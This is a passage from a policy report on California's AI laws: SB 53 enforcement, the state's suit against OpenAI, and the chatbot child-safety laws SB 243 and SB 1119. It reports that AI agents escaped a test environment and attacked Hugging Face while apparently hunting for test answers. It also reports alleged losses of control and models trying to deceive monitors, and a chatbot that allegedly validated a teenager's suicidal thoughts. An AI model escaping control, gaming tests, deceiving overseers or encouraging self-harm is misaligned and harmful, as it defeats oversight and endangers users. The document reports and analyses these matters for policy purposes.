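The rest of the industry's compliance is much harder to assess. Companies work out for themselves whether the law covers them, and National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises them to start with a "threshold analysis". California has no public register of large frontier developers and no central archive of their frameworks. Each company posts its framework, and any changes to it, on its own website. There is no official comparison of the frameworks, so finding out whether they have grown weaker or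 stronger since January would mean collecting every version from every site.

### The first alleged breach

The first prominent accusation came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed the claim (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026).

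The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the company's framework as requiring extra safeguards at that rating against behaviour like deceiving developers or hiding what the model can do. OpenAI released the model without those safeguards, saying they were needed only if a model could also work alone for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but pointed out that it had explained its reading in the safety report published with the model.

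If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI violated SB 53, even if the model never hurt anyone. OpenAI's position was that it had kept its promise. The answer depends on a few words that OpenAI wrote and then interpreted itself on the day it released the model.

The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later, it has not announced any finding on the complaint.

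### What the state has disclosed about incidents

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers must also send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. SB 53 exempts these reports and summaries from public-records requests. The office's first annual report on incidents, with anonymized and combined figures, isn't due until January 1, 2027.

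The public therefore does not know whether developers have reported any incidents, or how many. A low number would be hard to interpret anyway, because California's definition of a critical safety incident, which Illinois later copied, is narrow.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

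California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on September 30. His office was also checking more broadly whether AI companies were complying with state law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Around then, Bonta said his team was also looking very closely at Anthropic, Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta*. His suit, filed in San Francisco on November 16, names only OpenAI's company and the foundation connected to it.

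Bonta makes three main accusations in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*:

- OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in an environment that it knew they might escape. It missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
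- OpenAI misled its customers and the public by assuring them that it tested models in secure conditions with constant monitoring, and it did not follow its own internal policies.
- OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

The state also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported.

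OpenAI says that every major AI laboratory faces this problem and that the suit appears to single it out. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta's claims are still allegations, and the two sides disagree about how open OpenAI has been.

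California is suing OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's public nuisance law, but not under SB 53. Public nuisance law lets the state act against things that interfere with rights the whole community shares, traditionally things like river pollution. Here the nuisance is the alleged danger to anyone with a computer connected to the internet. In *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, Vinyas (2026) notes that most other states suing OpenAI have brought up rogue agents mainly because the company hid the risk from ChatGPT's users. California treats the owners of the attacked systems and the public as the victims.

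Bonta is asking a court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the danger. He also wants it to repay money and give up profits it gained through them, and to pay penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the fines.

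### Why the state may have left SB 53 out

One likely reason is that SB 53 provides for fines, while the older laws let a judge order a company to change its conduct, which seems to be what Bonta most wants.

The July attack is also hard to bring under SB 53. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, so it would probably count as a critical safety incident only under the clause on models that deceive their developers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive their monitors, but the state would also have to prove that the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

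SB 53's ban on misleading statements looks more promising, since Bonta's central complaint is that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. But that ban covers statements about catastrophic risk, and it exempts those a company made reasonably and in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law is probably easier to use because it also covers misleading statements about ordinary hacking. Bonta could still add an SB 53 claim later if he finds that OpenAI broke its published framework.

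In November 2026 four private groups, including Public Citizen, also sued under the Unfair Competition Law, asking the same court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and are already causing harm. They could not have sued for penalties under SB 53, because only the attorney general can do that.

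### Can a company be held to rules it wrote itself?

The main criticism of SB 53 is that developers write the frameworks they must follow. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law sets a very low floor: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it, and change it when necessary.

Defenders reply that publishing a promise makes it enforceable. ZwillGen, a law firm, warns large developers that they may have to rewrite their safety policies and then follow them rigorously, because misleading statements may now lead to civil liability. If lawyers are giving that advice, the law has probably made companies more careful about what they publish. It is less clear whether it makes them safer, since lawyers might also advise companies to promise less.

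The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute partly supports each side. Publication made it much easier for the Midas Project, a small organisation with no power to demand documents, to compare OpenAI's framework with its safety report and make a specific accusation that the company felt obliged to answer. But the rule was vague enough for OpenAI to argue that it had complied, and no official has publicly said who was right. Only the attorney general can enforce a company's promises, and he has not so far done so in public, so they are a weak constraint on a company that thinks it can win an argument about wording.

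The suit over the July attack does more to weaken the case for SB 53. The attack was the most serious AI incident publicly known during the law's first year, and the state used powers it had before SB 53 to investigate and sue. The state says OpenAI admitted the 80 losses of control to the attorney general's office, which was already investigating. OpenAI may also have told the Office of Emergency Services about some of them, but those reports are confidential. Its summaries of risk from internal use are also confidential, though they might show whether it had warned the state that its test environments could fail.

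Eleven months is too short a time to conclude that SB 53 has failed, and an investigation can take longer than that to become public. The law may also have had effects that outsiders cannot see, such as a company delaying a release because it had not finished the tests it had promised. But there is no public evidence of such a case, and there is no similar group of large American developers outside the law's reach to compare against, since a company that operates in California must comply wherever it has its headquarters.

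An audit like the one Illinois will require from 2028 would have helped with the February dispute by giving the public an opinion from someone other than OpenAI and its accuser, though the auditor would still have been interpreting OpenAI's own words.

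## How did California come to regulate companion chatbots?

SB 53 does not cover the death of a child whose parents blame a chatbot, because a single death falls far below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk. California's legislature addressed such cases in separate laws in 2025 and 2026. By then, families in several states had sued chatbot companies, and two of their cases particularly influenced California legislators.

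### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to customised characters. His mother sued the company for wrongful death and described the relationship as emotionally and sexually abusive, Newsday reported. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claim. In May 2025 the judge rejected that defence and let the case proceed as a claim about an unsafe product, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

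Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and coached him in planning his death.

Both companies changed their products after the suits. OpenAI announced that parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenagers', turn off features such as memory, and receive a notice if the system detected acute distress. In October 2025, Character.AI went further and said it would bar users under 18.

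Character.AI sells companionship, while most people use ChatGPT as a general assistant. A law limited to apps marketed as friends would not have covered ChatGPT, the product at issue in the Raine case.

### What SB 243 requires

Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 was already moving through the legislature when the Raines sued. The Senate approved the final version 33–3 and the Assembly 59–1 in September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), and Governor Newsom signed it on October 13.

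The definition of a companion chatbot in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) depends on what a system can do, including whether it can sustain a relationship with a user, and not on what its maker calls it. The law exempts three kinds of product:

- bots used only for customer service, business operations, technical help, internal research, or productivity and analysis related to source information
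- video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response

The word "only" narrows the exemption. An airline's booking bot is exempt, but an assistant that edits essays and also consoles a lonely teenager probably isn't. The Assembly committee's staff likewise treat ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as products that can be companion chatbots.

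Some duties apply whatever the user's age. Operators may let a chatbot talk to users only if they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line or similar service, and operators must publish its details. They must also warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and tell them that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Levi, McTigue and Slawe's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law*, from the law firm Skadden, points out that the law doesn't explain how to apply this reasonable-person test, and suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway.

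If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI. At least every three hours of continuing conversation, it must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

These protections are modest. A 15-year-old who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening would never reach the three-hour reminder. One who claims to be 19 might get none of the protections for minors, because SB 243 doesn't require operators to find out users' ages.

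From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols for handling suicidal thoughts, without including personal information. The count will be hard to interpret, since a rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that a company has become better at detecting distress.

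SB 243 relies on private lawsuits for enforcement. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Plaintiffs must prove they were injured, but they can claim the $1,000 without proving how much they lost. The law itself provides no fines and gives the attorney general no special role.

Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. In July 2025, the bill still required outside audits and gave every user the three-hour reminder, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators then replaced the audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and video games. Some supporters withdrew their support because of those changes, according to a floor analysis from the California Legislature.

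### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Many who wanted stricter rules preferred AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families and lobbies for children, sponsored the bill. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that the original version would also have banned social scoring systems and some facial recognition for children, and required a parent's written consent before a company trained a model on a child's personal information. Bauer-Kahan narrowed the bill before the final vote.

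The version that reached Newsom focused on the chatbot's behaviour. It would have barred operators from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct, including encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, disordered eating, violence or illegal activity, and engaging in sexually explicit interactions.

AB 1064's test was much more demanding than SB 243's. An operator with a sound protocol may comply with SB 243 even if its chatbot sometimes says something terrible, whereas AB 1064 would have required the operator to keep the product away from children if it could foresee such a failure.

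Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, the same week he signed SB 243. In his veto message, which appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but argued that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots altogether. He thought adolescents needed to learn to use AI safely and judge its output critically, which they could not do if the law kept them away from it. He promised to work with legislators the following year on a new bill building on SB 243.

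His worry about a ban was reasonable. A chatbot writes each reply anew, so no developer can test every conversation, and most could foresee that a determined teenager would occasionally get past the filters. If courts had read "foreseeably capable" strictly, companies would have been safest excluding children. Supporters of the bill could answer that a company with no safe product for children should wait until it has one. Common Sense Media presented AB 1064 in much this way, as basic safety requirements to meet before offering chatbots to minors.

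About two weeks after the veto, Character.AI announced a ban on minors, the outcome Newsom had feared, even though no law required it. The company presumably did so because the lawsuits had made young users too risky.

The bill's supporters blamed the veto on lobbying. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media complained of a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, judged that the governor had largely sided with the technology groups. Less than a day after the veto, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. In *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan cited the announcement to argue that AI companies put profits before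 children's lives.

### The rival ballot measures

Californians can bypass the governor by collecting enough signatures to put a proposal to the voters. Common Sense Media filed such a proposal soon after the veto. Its California Kids AI Safety Act would have banned student smartphones in schools and prohibited minors from using chatbots capable of erotic talk.

In December 2025, OpenAI filed a competing measure that largely repeated SB 243. Both measures said that the one with more "yes" votes would prevail, so OpenAI's could have cancelled the stricter one even if voters approved both. CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom, reported that critics called this manipulative.

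On January 9, 2026, the two sides announced that they had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children every year, submit to independent audits and offer parental controls. It would also have prohibited advertising aimed at children and required companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romance with children or making them emotionally dependent (Common Sense Media, 2026). The attorney general would have enforced the act.

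Common Sense Media gave up the smartphone ban and the ban on children using chatbots capable of erotic talk, though the joint measure still required safeguards against sexual content. Dropping the chatbot ban moved the group away from AB 1064 and towards the approach Newsom preferred. OpenAI, in turn, accepted audits, age checks and advertising limits that its own measure had largely left out.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said Common Sense Media had credibility with parents, voters and lawmakers, and that OpenAI needed public trust to operate (KQED, *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*). OpenAI was also facing several lawsuits over suicides and delusions. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said he would use whatever route got protections into law.

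Other child-safety groups objected to both the text and how the two partners had negotiated it. In a letter to legislators, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California said their main fears were that the text would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections and that its focus on "severe harms" would leave out mental and emotional distress. John Bennett, CITED's director, also objected that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI, without the advocates who had been working with Bauer-Kahan, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

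Bennett was particularly worried that if voters approved the measure, legislators would need a two-thirds majority to amend it, even if a new kind of chatbot made its rules obsolete within a year. Padilla had a similar objection to writing the rules into the state constitution, as the sponsors had first planned. He called the merger a significant breakthrough but wanted the legislature to handle the matter, with public hearings.

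In March 2026 a coalition published an open letter objecting that OpenAI was writing its own regulations. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then put the measure on hold, but Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks still built their new bills on its framework. By late April several committees had approved the Senate's SB 1119 and the nearly identical Assembly bill, AB 2023, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (2026).

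### What child advocates wanted from SB 1119

SB 1119 passed the Senate 39–0, and most of the argument over it was about details. Several groups thought it too weak on emotional attachment. The June draft would have stopped a chatbot from claiming to be conscious or human, and from flattering a child excessively to keep the conversation going. It did not clearly prohibit the chatbot from acting as a child's friend.

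A teachers' union, CFT, wanted SB 1119 to explicitly ban programming chatbots to simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, which had opposed the bill in April, offered to support it if legislators borrowed from a New York bill that built on AB 1064's language. The Center for AI and Digital Policy already supported SB 1119 but wanted it to prohibit training AI on children's conversations and using unpredictable rewards to hold a child's attention.

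Oakland Privacy wanted the protections to cover adults as well, but with audits every two years instead of every year.

### What business groups wanted

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade associations that opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it. In April the coalition had praised the bill's general approach, especially its use of California's existing age-signal system, but asked legislators to wait and learn from SB 243. Only SB 243's annual reports start in July 2027, but the coalition claimed that the whole law would take effect then.

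By July the coalition had more specific complaints. It thought companies could not predict what would cause severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child", since children vary so much in age and resilience. It wanted the bill to prohibit identifiable conduct instead of "excessively sycophantic" replies. It also wanted the legislature, not the attorney general, to define the role of audits. Finally, it considered the penalties too high. The June draft allowed fines of up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation, and every missed notice would have counted as a separate violation. A software fault that skipped one notice for 10,000 children could have exposed a company to $50 million in fines, even if no child was harmed.

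TechNet, the technology executives' coalition that had also fought the Illinois audit clause, concentrated on the overlap with SB 243. Operators would have had two sets of rules for notices to minors, two crisis protocols and two legal definitions of forbidden sexual material. TechNet asked legislators to harmonise these requirements. It also opposed the additional right to sue and the return of audits, which the industry had persuaded legislators to drop from SB 243.

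TechNet's best argument was probably against the time limits. The June draft set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which only a parent could change. Because the definition of a companion chatbot includes general assistants, the same limits would apply to a 17-year-old doing schoolwork and a 12-year-old confiding in a virtual boyfriend. TechNet wanted operators to set limits according to each product's risks, although that would leave the decision with companies that profit from longer use.

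The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, said annual risk assessments and audits would be disproportionately expensive for small companies. This objection is stronger in California than in Illinois, because California's chatbot rules lack the $500 million revenue threshold that protects small companies in Illinois. The network also said the privacy restrictions were too burdensome and the ban on excessive flattery was so vague that it might violate the First Amendment.

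### Why OpenAI supported the bill

OpenAI helped to shape California's chatbot law a year after it had sympathised with a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Sources told Forlini (*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, 2026) that the negotiations were occasionally heated. OpenAI told her that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved. Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill's duties on the ground that it doesn't allow users under 18.

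In a letter to Newsom on August 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) backed the bill's age checks, audits, parental controls and limits on advertising. The company had launched ChatGPT for Teens ten days earlier, with parental controls, break reminders and a ban on romantic role-play. OpenAI would therefore have met many of the bill's requirements at little extra cost, while some competitors still had to build the required features.

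OpenAI's main concern about the text seems to have been memory. The June draft would have required companies to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent allowed the chatbot to remember them. OpenAI argued that memory helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns and supports longer learning projects. The argument has some merit, because a chatbot that no longer has a record of Monday's talk of self-harm cannot connect it with what the child writes on Thursday. But memory also lets a chatbot sustain a relationship, which is the ability that brings it under the law. The company's policy chief wrote in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) that legislators had tried to preserve responsible uses of memory.

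On August 28, three days before the final vote, legislators also narrowed the situations in which families could sue, according to a Politico report cited in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. Altman had tried to reach Newsom that week, though a person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly. It is unclear whether OpenAI had anything to do with the amendment.

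Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026, along with a dozen other bills on children's safety online. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that SB 1119 had broader support than the social media law he signed the same day. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. OpenAI had told Newsom that implementing the law would bring opportunities to "improve key provisions", so the company will probably keep lobbying over it.

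## What must a companion chatbot do for a child under California's new law?

Adam's Law lets companies offer companion chatbots to children, but they must find out which users are under 18, limit how long those users can chat, and take reasonable measures against a long list of harmful behaviour. Most of these duties start on July 1, 2027.

Suppose Lucia, a 15-year-old in Fresno, downloads a general-purpose chatbot app in August 2027 and uses it for chemistry homework and to talk about her friends. Under the law's final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the company that offers the app is the operator, so the duties fall on it. The law would not apply if a university offered the chatbot only for teaching, or if an employer offered it only to its staff.

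### How the company learns that she is 15

The company can either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child.

If a company chooses to determine ages, it must start with a signal from the user's device. Under a separate California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, whoever sets up a phone or computer from January 2027 will have to enter the user's age or date of birth (CalMatters, 2026). The device then tells each app which of four age brackets the user belongs to: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. It does not pass on a name or birthday, so Lucia's app learns only that she is between 13 and 15. Companies must treat the signal as the main evidence of a user's age. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expects this to stop them from ignoring children on apps meant for adults.

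The signal is accurate only if whoever set up the device entered the user's correct date of birth. If Lucia inherited a phone that still had her father's date of birth on it, the app would receive an adult signal. The company must publish how it identifies users who are likely to be children and what it does when it finds one. The drafters evidently expected companies to look for other clues to a user's age, but did not specify any.

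A company that cannot get an age signal must use an age test from the state's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act. That act restricts addictive feeds for minors, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1043 (Wicks)*. This fallback will probably matter most for people who open a chatbot in a web browser, because the signal was designed for apps from app stores. A 2026 bill, AB 1856, would have extended the signal to websites, but by July legislators had cut a planned expansion of the age-signal law from the bill, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

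Alternatively, the company could give every user the protections for children, and would then need no age check. But a 40-year-old would get the same one-hour sessions as Lucia until the company actually knew he was an adult. Read literally, the clause would also stop Lucia's parents from relaxing her limits, since it allows changes only for users known not to be children. Few companies that run general-purpose assistants are likely to choose this.

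A company can also exclude children, as Anthropic does. Such a company must still determine users' ages and publish a general description of how it does so, but it doesn't have to assess risks, set default limits or undergo an audit.

### What the company must do before release

Before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company that admits children must assess the risks to them. The assessment has to cover four kinds of "covered harm" that a child's use of the chatbot might cause:

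- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights that the law protects
- illegal discrimination

The company must summarise the results of its tests for each harm and describe its methods, including the research it relied on and any child-safety experts it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can run, it must explain why it ran no other tests. This requirement is sensible because developers can tune a model to do well on tests they have already seen.

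The law sets no passing score for the risk assessment. The company can release the product once it has taken and documented measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it finds. It doesn't have to publish the assessment or send it to the state. Lucia's parents can read only the child safety policy, a public document that describes in general terms how the chatbot is designed to prevent harm and how the company meets its other duties.

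One assessment can cover a group of comparable chatbots, which should help a platform that offers thousands of custom characters. A company can also reuse an assessment it made for another law with a similar scope and effect.

The duty applies to new and modified products, so a chatbot already on the market on July 1, 2027 seems to need no assessment until the company materially changes it. Companies update their models so often that few chatbots are likely to stay exempt for long.

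### Time limits, notifications and memory

When Lucia first opens the app, it must have these default settings:

- A single continuous session lasts no more than one hour.
- She can chat for no more than two hours a day in total with the company's companion chatbots.
- Push notifications are off.
- The chatbot does not carry anything over from one conversation to the next.

Only a parent who has linked an account to Lucia's can change these settings. If her mother links one, she can adjust every setting, and the law puts no upper limit on what she can allow, so she could permit six hours a day. The company must also let her block Lucia's access completely, though the law requires this only for children under 16. The company must actively promote these controls, for example through reminders and tutorials.

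The time limits have gaps. The daily limit applies to each company separately, so Lucia could spend two hours with one company's chatbot and two more with a rival's. The law also doesn't define how long a break must be before a new session can start, so a company might let her begin her second hour after a few minutes.

For the memory setting, the law defines "persistent conversational memory" as using earlier conversations in later ones. If Lucia complains about her chemistry teacher on Monday, the chatbot should not bring him up on Thursday. But the definition excludes information that the company needs to keep a child safe, identify a user or apply the user's preferences. The chatbot may therefore remember that Lucia talked about self-harm on Monday, if that is necessary for her safety. This partly answers OpenAI's objection that a chatbot without memory could miss a worrying pattern.

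The rules loosen when she turns 16. The app may then store her old conversations and let her reopen them, as long as it does not use them to build a lasting profile of her. The law makes this exception only for users aged 16 and over, so the app probably cannot let a 15-year-old resume last week's chemistry session unless a parent has allowed it.

At 16 she may also get full memory by default, without a parent's permission, if the company has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safety measures. The controls might prevent the chatbot from recalling or continuing earlier conversations on subjects the company considers risky for children. They might also limit the number of exchanges in a conversation. The company initially decides whether its controls are "effective", and an auditor or a court may perhaps decide later.

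### What the chatbot may not do

The company must take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from doing any of these things with a child:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, drinking, drug use or disordered eating, or encouraging the child to cause physical or severe emotional harm to others
- engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material with the child, or depicting the child or anyone else in it, including in deepfakes
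- expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child
- claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion
- claiming to understand the child because of a special or unique relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using praise or flattery that is excessive for the context
- discouraging the child from taking breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
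- discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult or professional about a health or safety concern
- encouraging the child to get around parental controls or hide how much they use the chatbot
- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them
- trying to diagnose or treat the child's health, unless it is a regulated medical device designed for that purpose
- carrying advertisements that break the law's advertising rules

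Because the law requires "reasonable measures," a single reply telling Lucia that the chatbot loved her would not by itself prove a violation. A court would have to ask what the company had done to prevent such replies and whether it should have done more. AB 1064, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have been much stricter.

Some items on the list are easy to test. A company can ask its chatbot thousands of times whether it is conscious and count the wrong answers. Emotional reliance is harder to test for. Suppose Lucia writes that nobody else listens to her. The chatbot can presumably sympathise and suggest that she talk to her aunt. If it replies that she can always come to it instead, it is probably encouraging reliance. Many replies will fall in between, so engineers will have to decide how much warmth to train out of the chatbot.

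The ban on romance covers romantic interest "in the child". It would rule out a role-play in which the chatbot acts as Lucia's boyfriend, but probably not help with a love story about two other characters. The chatbot can still act as her friend if it does not claim to have feelings or a unique bond with her, although some of the bill's supporters wanted to ban simulated friendship too.

The law always allows a chatbot to give a child age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying or other unsafe situations. Without that clause, a cautious company might have made its chatbot change the subject whenever a child described being hit at home.

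During long conversations, the chatbot must also remind Lucia periodically that it is an AI system, in language suited to her age. Unlike SB 243, the new law has no fixed interval for these reminders.

### What happens when a child is in danger

California already requires a protocol for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts. Adam's Law also requires the company to write down and follow a more detailed protocol for children.

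The protocol must include timely support within the app, with a clear referral to a service such as a suicide hotline or crisis text line. For most worrying conversations, the law requires nothing more.

If the company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat that Lucia will attempt suicide or harm herself, it must do at least one of two things:

- **Notify a parent.** If a parent's account is linked to Lucia's, the company can alert that parent as soon as practicable, so long as doing so does not risk serious harm to her. It must also tell Lucia that it is alerting the parent.
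- **Give direct access to a crisis line.** The company can give Lucia a quick way to connect directly to 988, the national crisis line, or an equivalent service, either in the app or through her phone.

The company may both show the child a crisis line and notify a linked parent, but it only has to do one. Even if Lucia's mother has linked her account, the company can comply by showing Lucia a button that calls 988, without telling her mother. If no parent has linked an account, the crisis line is the only option.

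Companies do not always have to alert parents, though several news reports said they do. The legislators who wrote the bill gave the same impression in *A Victory for Children*, a California Senate press release that listed notice to a parent as a requirement whenever there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm.

There are reasons to give companies the choice. A parent may be the cause of the child's distress, and a teenager who expects her father to read an alert may stop confiding in anyone. But a parent can check on a child even if she never contacts a crisis line. For a linked account, the company must at least clearly warn the child that it may notify a parent.

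Notifying a parent becomes mandatory once the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot. The company must do so as soon as practicable, unless it has already notified a parent or notice is not practicable. It must also keep any record of conversations that indicate self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years, and it cannot delete the child's account during that time.

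A company must also keep records when it has notified a parent during a crisis. This duty does not seem to apply if the company chose the crisis line instead, unless it later learns of a death or serious self-harm. This looks like an oversight, and it gives companies a small reason to prefer the crisis line. Such records can be important evidence. For example, the complaint over Adam Raine's death quotes his final exchange with ChatGPT.

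### Advertising and personal data

Suppose Lucia tells the chatbot that she wants new running shoes, and later that she hates how she looks. The company may show her a clearly labelled advertisement for running shoes during that session, because she expressed interest in buying them. It may not use what she said about her appearance to sell her a diet plan.

Companies may choose advertisements for a child using only the child's age, approximate location, device and interest in products during the current session. They may not use this information to build a profile, or base advertisements on the child's activity on other companies' sites and apps. If Lucia explicitly asks for a recommendation, the chatbot can give her one.

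The company may not sell the personal information it gathers from Lucia through the chatbot. It may use or share the information only as necessary to provide or maintain a service she asked for, to protect safety and security, or to comply with the law. It also may not use "dark patterns" (designs that undermine a person's ability to choose) in the features and controls the law requires. A company that hid the parental controls behind six menus would probably break this rule.

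It is unclear whether a company can train its next model on Lucia's conversations. The company could argue that training is necessary to maintain the service, but a prosecutor could reply that the chatbot works well without her data. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked legislators to prohibit such training outright, but they did not.

### Who checks that the company complies

A company with a chatbot already on the market must complete its first independent child safety audit by January 1, 2029, so auditors will have to do much of the work in 2028. A company that enters the market later needs an audit before it launches. After the first audit, companies need another every two years and before any substantial change that their own risk assessment shows would increase the risk to children.

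Until January 1, 2032, the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. This spares start-ups a large expense they had complained about. But many specialised companion apps will presumably go without an audit for years, even though some are designed for the sort of relationship that worried legislators. Unlike the frontier-model laws, the clause does not mention affiliates' revenue, so a small subsidiary of a large technology group might argue that it is exempt too.

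The auditor checks whether the company has adopted policies to comply with each requirement and has followed them. The auditor's report must describe the company's measures against harm and how it tested them, assess its internal controls, and explain any material deviations from the law. Auditors can see all the documents they reasonably need, though the company can forbid them from copying anything or taking notes.

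The public sees only a high-level summary of the audit report, which the company posts on its website within 90 days. The company also sends the attorney general a summary within 30 business days. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", possibly with redactions, and must keep it confidential. In Illinois, by contrast, a frontier developer must publish a redacted copy of the whole audit report.

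The law contains two versions of its audit section, and which one takes effect depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, became law. It did on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), so the second version should apply. That version leaves out detailed rules on auditors' independence and competence, as well as a requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 has its own independence rules for auditors who register with the state.

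But the state has until January 1, 2029 to open that register, and auditors don't have to be on it before then. The first round of audits is due by the same date, so unregistered auditors may do most of it unless the state opens the register early. Adam's Law still defines an audit as the work of an "independent third-party auditor", but there may be few rules about what "independent" means until the second round.

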